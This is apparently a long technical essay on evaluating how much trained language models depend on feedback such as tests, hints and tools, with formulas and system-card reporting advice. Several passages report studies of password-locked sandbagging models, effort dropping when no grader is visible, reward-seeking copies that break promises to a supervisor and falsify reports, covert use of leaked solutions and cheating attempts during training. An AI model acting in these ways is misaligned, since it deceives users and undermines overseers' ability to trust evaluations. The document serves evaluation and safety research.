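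They propose a measure called Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

For $k = 1$, every threshold has equal weight. As $k$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to thresholds close to zero, so pass@k increasingly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

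In the invented example, Model A solves 80% of problems at least a fifth of the time, which is too often for it to be guessing from a long list of possible answers. Model B solves 40% of problems that often. If the threshold is raised to half the time, Model A solves none and Model B still solves 40%. A low threshold is therefore better for finding a skill that has become less reliable, as long as guessing can't reach it, and a high threshold is better for judging what a user can count on in one attempt.

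The choice of threshold also matters in real data. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on five kinds of mathematics problem unlike those used in training. Before reinforcement learning, it solved an average of 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After one common form of reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

Checking the reasoning is another way to find lucky answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if another model judged both its reasoning and its final answer correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

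Yue and colleagues also considered guessing, and checked solutions by hand. Of 25 very hard school maths problems that their starting model sometimes solved, 24 had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. So the starting model's rare successes on these problems were not all luck, although the sample is small and the two studies used different models. An evaluator who relies on pass@k for mathematics should check the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the model seldom solves. For programs, a guess is very unlikely to pass a thorough test suite.

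### What brief training can recover

To test whether training can bring back a hidden skill, researchers need a model that they know has one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by teaching them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote good programs when given the password and otherwise imitated a 1-billion-parameter model.

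A password-locked model shows, in extreme form, a skill that appears only with the right cue. It has a large removal gap even though it has lost no ability. The password contains no information about the task, so it works like sham feedback that restores the full score.

Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked models without using the password. When a task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one distinct group of problems also unlocked the skill on other groups.

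An evaluator should therefore expect a skill that is present but hidden to recover quickly. Slow or partial recovery is harder to interpret, because the demonstrations may be poor. When a weaker model supplied the demonstrations, the locked models improved but did not perform as well as they did with the password. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, a gap remained even after training on reference explanations. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate brought performance very close to the full level on every task.

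In a removal test, the evaluator can collect successful answers that the trained model gave with feedback, then train it to produce them from the request alone. These answers suit the model's way of working, so if it fails to recover, an unsuitable teacher is unlikely to be the reason. The evaluator must score the model on different problems, since the answers may contain facts that came from the feedback. If nobody has good demonstrations but a verifier can recognise good answers, reinforcement learning can also work. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, it recovered most of the hidden performance as long as the weak demonstrations it started from were good enough.

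Brief training might reteach a lost skill instead of revealing one the model still has. Greenblatt and colleagues knew the skill was there because they had hidden it themselves, and they note that this isn't always clear with other models. Giving the starting model the same training doesn't fully solve the problem, because it shows how much the training improves a model that already has the skill, but not how quickly the training could teach a model that lacks it.

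A weaker model that never had the skill would make a useful extra control. Suppose such a model also begins at 32% and reaches 41% after the same 25 steps. Model A's fast recovery would be weak evidence of hidden ability, because the training could have taught it that much from scratch. If the weaker model reached only 34%, hidden ability would be the better explanation for Model A's recovery. Keeping the training very short and testing on kinds of problems it didn't include also makes fresh learning a less likely explanation.

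These experiments used models from 2024 that Greenblatt and colleagues had deliberately locked. A long reinforcement-learning run could suppress a skill in a way that is harder to undo, although models locked from the beginning of their training gave broadly similar results. Whether a model remembered the skill or relearned it may matter less to the developer than it does for the diagnosis. If 25 training steps restore the score and it holds up on new problems, the model is fit to release for use without feedback in either case.

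### When the model sees no grader

A model might also have the skill but try less hard when nobody seems to be checking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. This is the author's impression from using the systems, not a measurement, but it is a reason to record effort in both arms of a removal test. Evaluators can compare how long the model's reasoning is, how many tool calls it makes, and how often it checks its answer before submitting.

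A model's conduct may also depend on what it thinks its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the beliefs of two copies of the same model, training each on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave.

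If both copies wrote in the style their own grader preferred, beliefs about the grader were guiding their behaviour. The measure is

$$\text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f),$$

where each rate is how often a copy's code has feature $f$. Setting the grader against someone else matters because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader wants.

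Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the versions sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also gives results for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to complete the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

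These experiments changed what the models believed about the grader but didn't remove it or measure skill, so they can't show that a model does worse work when nobody is grading it. The trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. A null result would also have been ambiguous, because the invented documents don't always influence a model's behaviour. The experiments do show that training can make conduct depend more on beliefs about grading, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model behaves the same way in both arms when only one looks graded.

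A simple check is to send the request without feedback in two versions, identical except that one says hidden tests will score the answer. If that statement raises the trained model's score much more than the starting model's, some of the drop probably comes from conduct rather than lost ability. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against this, because models can be suspicious of what a prompt tells them. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training for that reason, and they describe a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict in a prompt as a test and sided with the user.

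The same concern applies to recovery by brief training. Reinforcement learning still uses a grader even when the input contains no feedback, and a model may learn to work hard on requests that look like that training. After the score recovers, the evaluator should therefore test the model again on ordinary user requests that don't mention tests or scores, and grade the answers afterwards.

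## Measuring reliance on a hint from the model's own probabilities

Apart from the replays of saved reasoning, the tests so far judge a model by its answers. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also take a solution the model wrote with a hint and compute how probable that exact solution is with and without the hint. If the hint makes the solution far more probable, the model may not write it for a user who supplies no hint. This comparison gives hint reliance, which Xia and colleagues penalise when they train their hinter.

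### Two scoring passes

To measure a model's reliance on one hint for one problem, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Sample several solutions with the hint in the input, and keep the correct ones.
2. Give the model the problem, the hint and one of these solutions. Record the probability it assigns to each token of the solution, given everything before that token, and add up the logarithms.
3. Do the same with the hint deleted and the solution unchanged.
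4. Subtract the total without the hint from the total with it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other correct solutions and average the results.

For a problem $q$, a hint $h$ and a solution $\tau$, step 4 computes

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q).$$

Suppose a solution contains a factorisation, and the hint raises the model's probability of writing it at that point from 0.2 to 0.8. If every other token is equally probable with and without the hint, the solution's reliance is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. A reliance of zero means the hint made no difference to the solution's probability.

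The scoring passes take little compute because the model generates no text in them. They require access to the probabilities the model assigns to text the evaluator supplies, so someone who can only send prompts and read answers can't use this method.

The scoring also has to use the same settings as the sampling. Xia and colleagues test their models at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the more probable tokens, and with a cut-off that excludes the least probable ones. An evaluator who samples this way but scores with unadjusted probabilities measures a different distribution from the one that produced the solutions. With the cut-off applied, if a solution contains a token that is excluded once the hint is removed, that token has a probability of zero without the hint and the solution's reliance is infinite.

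### The guarantee

Let $p_h$ be the model's success rate with the hint and $p$ its success rate without it. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is the chance of being correct, multiplied by the chance of writing that solution given that the answer is correct:

$$P_h(\tau) = p_h \, P_h(\tau \mid \text{correct}), \qquad P(\tau) = p \, P(\tau \mid \text{correct}).$$

Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

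$$\rho(\tau) = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \log\frac{P_h(\tau \mid \text{correct})}{P(\tau \mid \text{correct})}.$$

Averaging over the correct solutions that the model writes with the hint gives hint reliance, $\rho_c$:

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_h(\cdot \mid \text{correct}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big).$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much the mix of correct solutions changes when the hint is present, and it is never negative. Reliance is therefore at least $\log(p_h/p)$, which rearranges to

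$$p \ge p_h \, e^{-\rho_c}.$$

If a model succeeds 60% of the time with a hint and its reliance is 1.1, its success rate without the hint must be at least $0.60 \times e^{-1.1}$, or about 20%. Suppose the evaluator then runs the model without the hint and measures 30%. The ratio of success rates accounts for $\ln(0.60/0.30)$, or 0.69, of the reliance, and the change in the mix of solutions accounts for the remaining 0.41.

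The bound applies to one problem and one hint, so it should be computed for each problem before averaging. Its accuracy also depends on the estimates used to compute it. With eight attempts per hint, as in Xia and colleagues' training, an estimate of reliance may rest on a single correct solution.

### What dividing by length does

Long solutions have more tokens at which the two probabilities can differ, so they tend to have higher reliance. Xia and colleagues divide each solution's reliance by its number of tokens to reduce this bias, but the guarantee holds only for the undivided total.

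A 2,000-token solution with an average reliance of 0.01 per token has a total reliance of 20. Even if the model always succeeds with the hint, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about two in a billion without it. Putting the per-token average into the same formula gives $e^{-0.01}$, about 0.99, which looks like almost perfect transfer. In training, Xia and colleagues also divide the average by 0.3 to make the penalty stricter, which gives a weight of 0.97. To have a total reliance of 1.1, as in the worked example, a 2,000-token solution would have to average 0.00055 per token.

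Totals for real reasoning models can be far above 20. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with hints that described the physical set-up but did none of the algebra. The correct solutions written with these hints had total reliance of 400 to 580. At 400, the bound is on the order of 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A 10,000-token solution with that total would have a reliance of only 0.04 per token, and would get a weight of about 0.88 in Xia and colleagues' training.

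Yang's hints helped while they were in the input. With the set-up supplied, the model at least partly solved 35% of hard problems within eight attempts, compared with 6% without it. Yang phased the hints out over training, and the model did not keep the benefit. On 87 new problems, it scored 0.9 points higher than a model trained without hints, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.2. A model trained with a generic checklist of the same length, in effect a sham hint, did about as well.

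This result is consistent with high reliance predicting poor transfer, but the bound doesn't imply it, because a guarantee near zero is compatible with any success rate. The identity also compares two inputs to the same fixed weights, so it doesn't show how training on hinted solutions will change those weights.

### When high reliance is harmless

A model may have high reliance because it would solve the problem another way without the hint. Suppose it can solve a problem by algebra or by geometry, and succeeds 60% of the time with or without a hint that suggests algebra. With the hint, 95% of its correct solutions use algebra. Without it, 95% use geometry. The removal gap is zero, but even if the hint changes nothing within either method, the divergence is

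$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65,$$

so the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 4%.

Most of the reliance in Yang's experiment must come from the model writing different correct solutions, unless its chance of success without the hint was extremely small. If a hint raised the success rate from one in a million to certainty, the ratio of success rates would contribute only 13.8 of the 400, and the different solutions would contribute at least 386.

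Those solutions may differ only in wording. If an announced hint raises the probability of a phrase like "Given the hint, ..." from one in a million to one in ten, the phrase alone adds 11.5 to the total, even if the mathematics that follows is the same.

Studies of related training methods suggest that wording strongly affects the model's probabilities. These methods score a model's solution with and without a reference solution in the input, then train the model towards the probabilities it assigns when it can see the reference. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this work, notes that seeing the reference changes the model's behaviour at every token, including those already correct. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities of a few stylistic words shifted much more than those of mathematically meaningful words.

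In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) took solutions that a 4-billion-parameter model had written from the question alone and rescored them with hidden reference material in the input. About 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total absolute difference between the two sets of scores. In a separate check, they gave the model an outline of the solution as the hidden material and had it continue from points where the difference was large. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations referred openly to the outline and 64 showed signs of correcting a mistake.

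An evaluator who finds high reliance should list the tokens that contribute most and read them in context. If these tokens are mostly remarks about the hint, the total is weak evidence about the model's skill. If they include the key step of the solution, the model may well need the hint to find it.

### Reliance during training

Xia and colleagues tracked reliance per token in training runs with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the hinter earned its reward only for producing a mixture of right and wrong attempts, and reliance climbed steadily. With the penalty, reliance stayed low, and the models ended up more accurate without hints.

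With a stricter penalty, correct solutions stayed more probable without the hint, but the hints helped the model solve fewer of the problems on which every attempt had failed. Xia and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on the smaller model, and all three led to higher accuracy without hints than using no penalty.

The rising curve doesn't show that the model solving the problems became more dependent on hints. The hinter was also training, and its more explicit hints could raise reliance even if that model had not changed.

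Penalising reliance also doesn't ensure that training with hints will help, because the result depends on how much the model trains on hinted attempts. *Teach to Learn* scores hints partly by the same difference in log-probability, and its full method gradually reduces the influence of hinted attempts on training. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 53.8% on nine mathematics benchmarks without hints, compared with 47.6% after ordinary training. When hinted attempts kept a fixed weight throughout, it scored only 45.0%.

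### Ranking hints and tracking checkpoints

Hint reliance is most useful for comparing hints for the same problem and model. Suppose two hints both raise the success rate to 50%, but one has a reliance of 0.7 and the other 3.0. The success rate without a hint is then guaranteed to be at least about 25% based on the first hint and 2.5% based on the second, so a developer would have good reason to train with the first. Even when reliance totals are too large to give a useful guarantee, ranking hints by reliance can help identify those that supply a key step, as long as someone reads a sample of them.

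To track checkpoints, an evaluator should use the same problems and hints for each one. Otherwise, the curve reflects changes in the hints as well as changes in the model. Each checkpoint should write its own solutions, because the identity applies only to solutions sampled from the model being scored. The evaluator should also measure the starting model in the same way.

As with added dependence, a rise in reliance is not necessarily bad news. In this invented case, the divergence is 0.30 at both checkpoints:

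| Checkpoint | Success with hint | Success without hint | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 20% | 0.99 |
| Late | 80% | 30% | 1.28 |

Reliance goes up because success with the hint doubled, while success without it rose by only 50%. A user without hints is still better off with the later checkpoint.

Reliance can't replace running the model without hints. It is measured only on correct solutions written with the hint, so it misses any that the model would find only without one, and its guarantee is usually too weak to support a decision about release. Unaided runs also make reliance more informative, because once the evaluator knows both success rates, subtracting $\log(p_h/p)$ from the reliance leaves the divergence, the part that comes from solving the problem differently.

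When a model very rarely succeeds without the hint, measuring reliance can show that it is able to solve the problem even if every unaided run fails. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row. If it succeeds half the time with a hint and its total reliance is 5.5, the bound implies that its unaided success rate is at least about one in 500. Totals that low are realistic only for short solutions.

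### Test output and critiques

The same scoring can work with other kinds of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) add runtime errors or a judge's comments to the input and rescore the model's attempts. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*, the model writes one, and the user replies "Don't include n." With that reply in the input, the model assigns lower probabilities to a few tokens around the mistake in its original program.

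Hübotter and colleagues use these differences to train models, and in this example they score the attempt that drew the complaint. A measure of reliance on feedback would need to score successful revisions instead. Suppose a model's first median function fails a test, and the model writes a correct one after seeing the failure message. The evaluator would score the correct function with the request, the failed function and the message in the input, and would then have to decide what to delete from that input.

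Deleting only the message measures reliance on the information in it. The instruction to revise has to be neutral, because "your earlier attempt failed" is still a verdict. Deleting the failed program as well gives the input that a user without tests would send, and the bound then applies to the model's success on a first attempt. However, a revision often contains sentences about the earlier program, such as what was wrong with it. These would be very improbable in a first attempt, so the total could be huge even if the model could easily have written the code. Those sentences can't be left out of the score, because the identity holds only for the model's whole output.

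Feedback also depends on what the model has just written, while a hint can stay the same for every attempt. An evaluator would therefore have to collect many first drafts, each with its own feedback, and score the revisions of each draft. In longer conversations, every round needs its own comparison, and the score should include only the model's text, not the test output between its turns. *Teach to Learn* similarly notes that when a model uses tools, new observations can change the guidance it needs at each step.

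This method can't measure the value of a "correct" verdict that ends the conversation, because there is no later text to score. The evaluator has to run the model with and without the verdict instead.

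## Reporting the result in evaluations and system cards

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model before release and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and general capabilities. Google spreads similar material over several documents. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives "essential information" such as known limitations, and refers readers to a technical report for more detail. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks.

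A feedback-removal result could go in an evaluation report or a system card. A figure such as "45% without tests" is of little use on its own, because readers can't tell whether the model did better or worse than before training, or whether it was evaluated under conditions like their own.

### A worked entry

The table fills in the details a reader needs, using the invented coding model from the design section. The task count, budgets and settings I have added are also invented.

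| What to report | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Feedback channel | Results of visible unit tests, with expected and actual values |
| How the evaluator removed it | Disconnected the test runner and deleted the test files; both prompts list the required function names and conventions |
| Check on the removal | No feedback messages without the channel, two per problem with it |
| Condition that matches use | One program and no tests, for customers who send only a request |
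| Baselines | The checkpoint before this training, and a matched control |
| Budgets | Three programs and about 9,000 tokens with the channel; one program and about 3,000 tokens without |
| Tasks and scoring | 1,000 problems absent from training, scored on hidden tests; unfinished programs count as wrong |
| Model and settings | The release checkpoint at its default effort level, with no other model answering in its place |

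The results need their own table. Its last column gives the share of problems on which the two conditions had different outcomes, so readers can check the intervals.

| Quantity | Scores compared (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Problems that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal gap, trained model | 80 with, 45 without | 35 (31.5 to 38.5) | 45% |
| Removal gap, starting model | 50 with, 40 without | 10 (7.0 to 13.0) | 24% |
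| Added dependence | The two gaps above | 25 (20.4 to 29.6) | |
| Change since the start, without tests | 45 now, 40 before | +5 (1.7 to 8.3) | 29% |
| Forgone gain | 58 for the control, 45 for the trained model | 13 (9.3 to 16.7) | 37% |

The interval for added dependence treats the two gaps as independent. The developer could then describe the result like this:

> We trained this model on programming problems with unit-test results in its input. It solves 45% of problems without test results, which is the score that applies to most customers, since they will not supply tests. With test results and three programs per problem, it solves 80%. Before this training, it solved 40% without test results and 50% with them. We found no overall loss of unaided skill. However, a copy that we trained on the same problems without ever showing it test results solves 58% without them, so customers who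 have no tests would do better with that copy. Sham test results raise the trained model's score only from 45% to 47%, which suggests that it relies on the information in real test results.

The paragraph opens with the condition customers will face and includes the unflattering comparison with the control. It also gives what the developer thinks caused the gap and the evidence for it. If the score without tests had fallen below 40%, the developer would also need to report whether rewording the prompt, sampling more attempts or training briefly without tests had restored it.

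Published comparisons often record less than this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclose about their tests for dangerous capabilities. For one set of cybersecurity tests, the methodological details include the execution environment (Bash and Python) and the baseline scores. These details are useful, but a reader who knows that an agent could run Python still can't tell whether the agent was notified when its answer was right.

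### A prompt to keep trying

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a two-arm comparison on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Automatic verifiers award up to 16 flags for each vulnerability. Anthropic ran five trials per vulnerability in each arm, with a limit of 300 turns.

In the plain arm, the model made one uninterrupted attempt. In the other arm, called AutoNudge, when the model stopped early without reaching the top level, the test software told it to keep trying in the same conversation. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in the plain arm and 12.61 with AutoNudge, a difference of 0.81, or about 5% of the flags available.

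The prompt gives the model feedback even though it contains no technical help. The model gets it only when it has not fully succeeded, so it can infer from "keep trying" that it hasn't finished. The prompt can also lead to more work, since a model that stops at turn 120 in the plain arm may go on to turn 300 in the arm with the prompt. The 0.81 flags are the combined effect of the feedback, the encouragement and the extra turns. A third arm that sent the same prompt whenever the model stopped, whether or not it had succeeded, would remove the feedback but keep the encouragement and the extra turns.

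Anthropic reports complete exploits only for the two arms combined, as 222 of 410 runs. Each arm had 205 runs, so the plain arm could account for anywhere from 17 to 205 of the 222 exploits. The similar flag averages make an extreme split very unlikely, but we can't tell from them whether the prompts produced five more complete exploits or thirty. Reporting a total for each arm would have answered this without further runs.

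An earlier Anthropic post on exploit evaluations appears to describe the same pair of arms, except that the prompts could also warn the model to wrap up as it neared the turn limit, and each arm had three trials. A warning to wrap up might save work that would otherwise be left unfinished, which is a different kind of help from being told to continue. Comparing gaps between models therefore requires knowing which version of the prompts each model received. Anthropic also gave the benchmark's authors all the results and transcripts, and they verified the results, which is good practice.

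This comparison may not stay useful for long, because scores are reaching the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

### Scores with and without tools

The same card gives several capability scores with and without tools. Chartography tests how well a model reads specialised charts, and GDP.pdf consists of questions about professional documents. In BenchCAD, the model writes code to reproduce a mechanical part from pictures, and the score is the overlap between its part and the original. The table gives Fable 5.1's scores and the gaps for two earlier releases. I multiplied the BenchCAD scores by 100.

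| Benchmark | Fable 5.1, with / without tools | Gap, Fable 5.1 | Gap, Fable 5 | Gap, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 65.0 / 60.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Chartography | 86.2 / 42.6 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 53.4 |
| BenchCAD | 84.3 / 43.7 | 40.6 | 29.9 | 45.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 85.1 / 85.4 | −0.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

A customer who uploads a wind-rose diagram to a chat window that can't run code should expect performance close to the 42.6 score, so a developer that advertised only the 86.2 would mislead them.

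Some of these gaps measure more than feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools include web search, which supplies facts, and code execution, which can check a calculation. BenchCAD comes closest to a feedback-removal test. Anthropic attributes much of the gain there to tools that let the model inspect its intermediate results, so it can, for example, see that a hole is in the wrong place and move it. But the tools also include image cropping, which helps the model read the original pictures.

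Fable 5.1 scored 6.1 points higher than Fable 5 on BenchCAD without tools, so customers benefit even if they don't use tools. The gap between its scores with and without tools is also 10.7 points larger, which might look like growing dependence on tools. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 had nearly equal scores without tools, 37.6 and 36.6, and Opus 5 did much better with them. Most of the variation in the gap therefore comes from how well each model uses the tools.

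The evaluator also has to make sure that tools don't give the model the answers. For the runs with web access, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. It also had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript, and it regraded answers as incorrect if they were confirmed to have come from such a source. Without these precautions, part of the 4.1-point gap could have come from copied answers.

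### Earlier releases are not starting models

None of these gaps can show whether training created dependence, because that requires a comparison with the model training started from. The card's capability summary instead compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI similarly compares GPT-6 Astra's safety with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a comparison between Anthropic's next release, Mythos 5.2, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled.

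An earlier release is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to upgrade. It is a poor substitute for the starting model because it may differ in size and original training data, and it has had its own reinforcement learning. If Fable 5 already depended heavily on tools, comparing it with an equally dependent successor would show no increase in dependence.

Developers can still compare releases, and should look for a cause if a new model scores higher than its predecessor with feedback but lower without it. GDP.pdf shows the reverse pattern. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score with tools fell from 87.1 to 85.1, while the score without them rose from 82.7 to 85.4.

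Readers also need to know whether the channel was in the model's input during training. The card's section on training data and process names the broad sources of data and the aim of later training, but doesn't list the tools or test results available to the model during training. Some developers comment on how their tests relate to training. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 was not specifically trained for cyber tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. A similar statement about feedback during training would make many existing with-and-without scores easier to interpret.

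### Naming the model that was tested

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards. When those safeguards flag a request, an older model usually answers it. Anthropic therefore states which version it tested in each evaluation. It tests Mythos to show what the underlying model can do and Fable to show what the public gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors.

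A safeguard that hands requests to another model can change a result completely. In one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in coding tasks, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure correctly describes the product, but it is little evidence about the new model. In a removal test, test output might trigger a safeguard more often than a plain request would. The arms with and without test output would then involve different mixtures of models, so an evaluator should report the share of answers that came from each model in each arm.

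Outside testers may also receive a version that is never released to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that METR, which evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. A removal gap measured on the early version might not hold for the released one, because later training could have changed unaided skill, use of feedback, or both.

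Settings matter as much as the checkpoint. Gray Swan, a security company that ran the hidden-instruction tests, found that in its results for earlier system cards, the models had been thinking in runs it had labelled "without thinking". The default in Anthropic's interface had changed, so leaving the setting blank turned thinking on. A mistake like this in a removal test would make the gap look close to zero.

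Smaller errors of this kind are common enough that readers should look for a card's latest version. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections.

An evaluator should use the same effort level with and without feedback and report which level it was, because more effort doesn't always raise the score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher levels it made more small, unrequested changes, which the scoring rules treat as failures. "Best available setting" is ambiguous if the best setting with feedback is not the best one without it.

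### Percentages of what

A percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. To test honesty, Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the solution had been left somewhere in the project, such as in an earlier version of the code, and measured how often a model used the solution without telling the user. The system card has two charts of this rate, one for all tasks and one for only the tasks in which the model found the solution. The text gives a rate of 70.1% for Mythos 5.1 without specifying which rate it is, so the reader has to match the number to a chart.

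The choice of denominator can make a large difference. Suppose the model found the leaked answer in 80% of tasks. If 70.1% is a share of all tasks, the model used the answer without saying so in about 88% of the tasks where it found the answer. If 70.1% is a share of only those tasks, it did so in about 56% of all tasks.

These tasks also show that an evaluator can remove the obvious channel and leave another one open. For example, deleting the tests from a project doesn't help much if the finished solution is still in its version history.

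Anthropic handles a similar choice well elsewhere in the same card. When measuring how often the model mentioned a grader during training, Anthropic counted a transcript as negative if the prompt had announced the grader. Excluding those transcripts would also have been reasonable. Anthropic calculated the rates both ways and reports that the order of the groups and the flat trend stayed the same.

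In removal tests, this choice arises with unfinished answers. In the worked entry, the trained model solves 450 of 1,000 problems without tests, or 45%. If 100 of its programs were unfinished and the developer dropped them, the score would become 450 of 900, or 50%. The removal gap would shrink from 35 points to 30 with no change in the model, if every program in the other arm was finished. The entry therefore has to include the number of unfinished answers in each arm and how the evaluator counted them.

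Excluding whole tasks is safer if the rule doesn't depend on the tested model's results. For ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program, Anthropic left out 34 of 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the tests. For a legal benchmark, it identified 16 of 1,251 problems as defective before running the model.

Relative and absolute changes can also be confused. For a test of rediscovering 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Help Net Security gives scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and calls this a 10.2% relative increase. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% reduction in missed vulnerabilities, from 18.7% to 10.4%. A developer could choose whichever of the three figures sounds best, so developers should always report the two original scores.

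### What a standard error covers

Anthropic reports standard errors for two related command-line benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 66 tasks with 15 trials each, and the standard errors for the models tested were 1.6 to 2 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 52.6% over 70 tasks with 10 trials each, and the standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points.

Anthropic explains the larger figure by noting that a given model's success rate is at least 80% or at most 20% on two thirds of the science tasks. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks rather than variation between runs.

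The smaller figure may leave that source of uncertainty out. Treating all 990 of Fable 5.1's trials on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as independent gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.558 \times 0.442}{990}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, the bottom of the reported range. The same calculation for Mythos 5.1's 660 trials gives 1.9. If that is how Anthropic calculated them, these standard errors are too small for a claim about command-line tasks in general. A developer reporting a removal gap can avoid this doubt by saying whether its interval covers new tasks or only new runs of the same ones.

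### What training rewarded

A gap between the arms may partly reflect cheating that feedback made possible, or the model behaving differently when it thinks nobody is grading it. Information about training helps readers judge both possibilities, and the Fable 5.1 system card includes more of it than usual.

Anthropic used another Claude model to search training transcripts for remarks about graders. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model being trained made such remarks in most long coding episodes, even though the prompts mentioned no grader, and the rate stayed roughly constant through training. In environments concerned with alignment and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. These results allow a comparison with the start of training, but of the model's conduct rather than its skill.

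Removing visible feedback may not make the model think it is unobserved. An evaluator can count the model's remarks about graders with and without the feedback and report both rates. If the rates are similar, a difference in effort is less likely to explain the gap in performance, although the model may think about graders without writing it down. This issue has become more pressing because, according to Help Net Security, the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model.

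The card reports attempts to cheat separately from cheating that was rewarded. In a large family of coding environments, training rewarded Mythos 5.1 for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes. Either figure alone could mislead readers about the size of the problem. The rate of rewarded cheating is better evidence of what training reinforced, while the rate of attempts is a better guide to what the model may try in a new setting.

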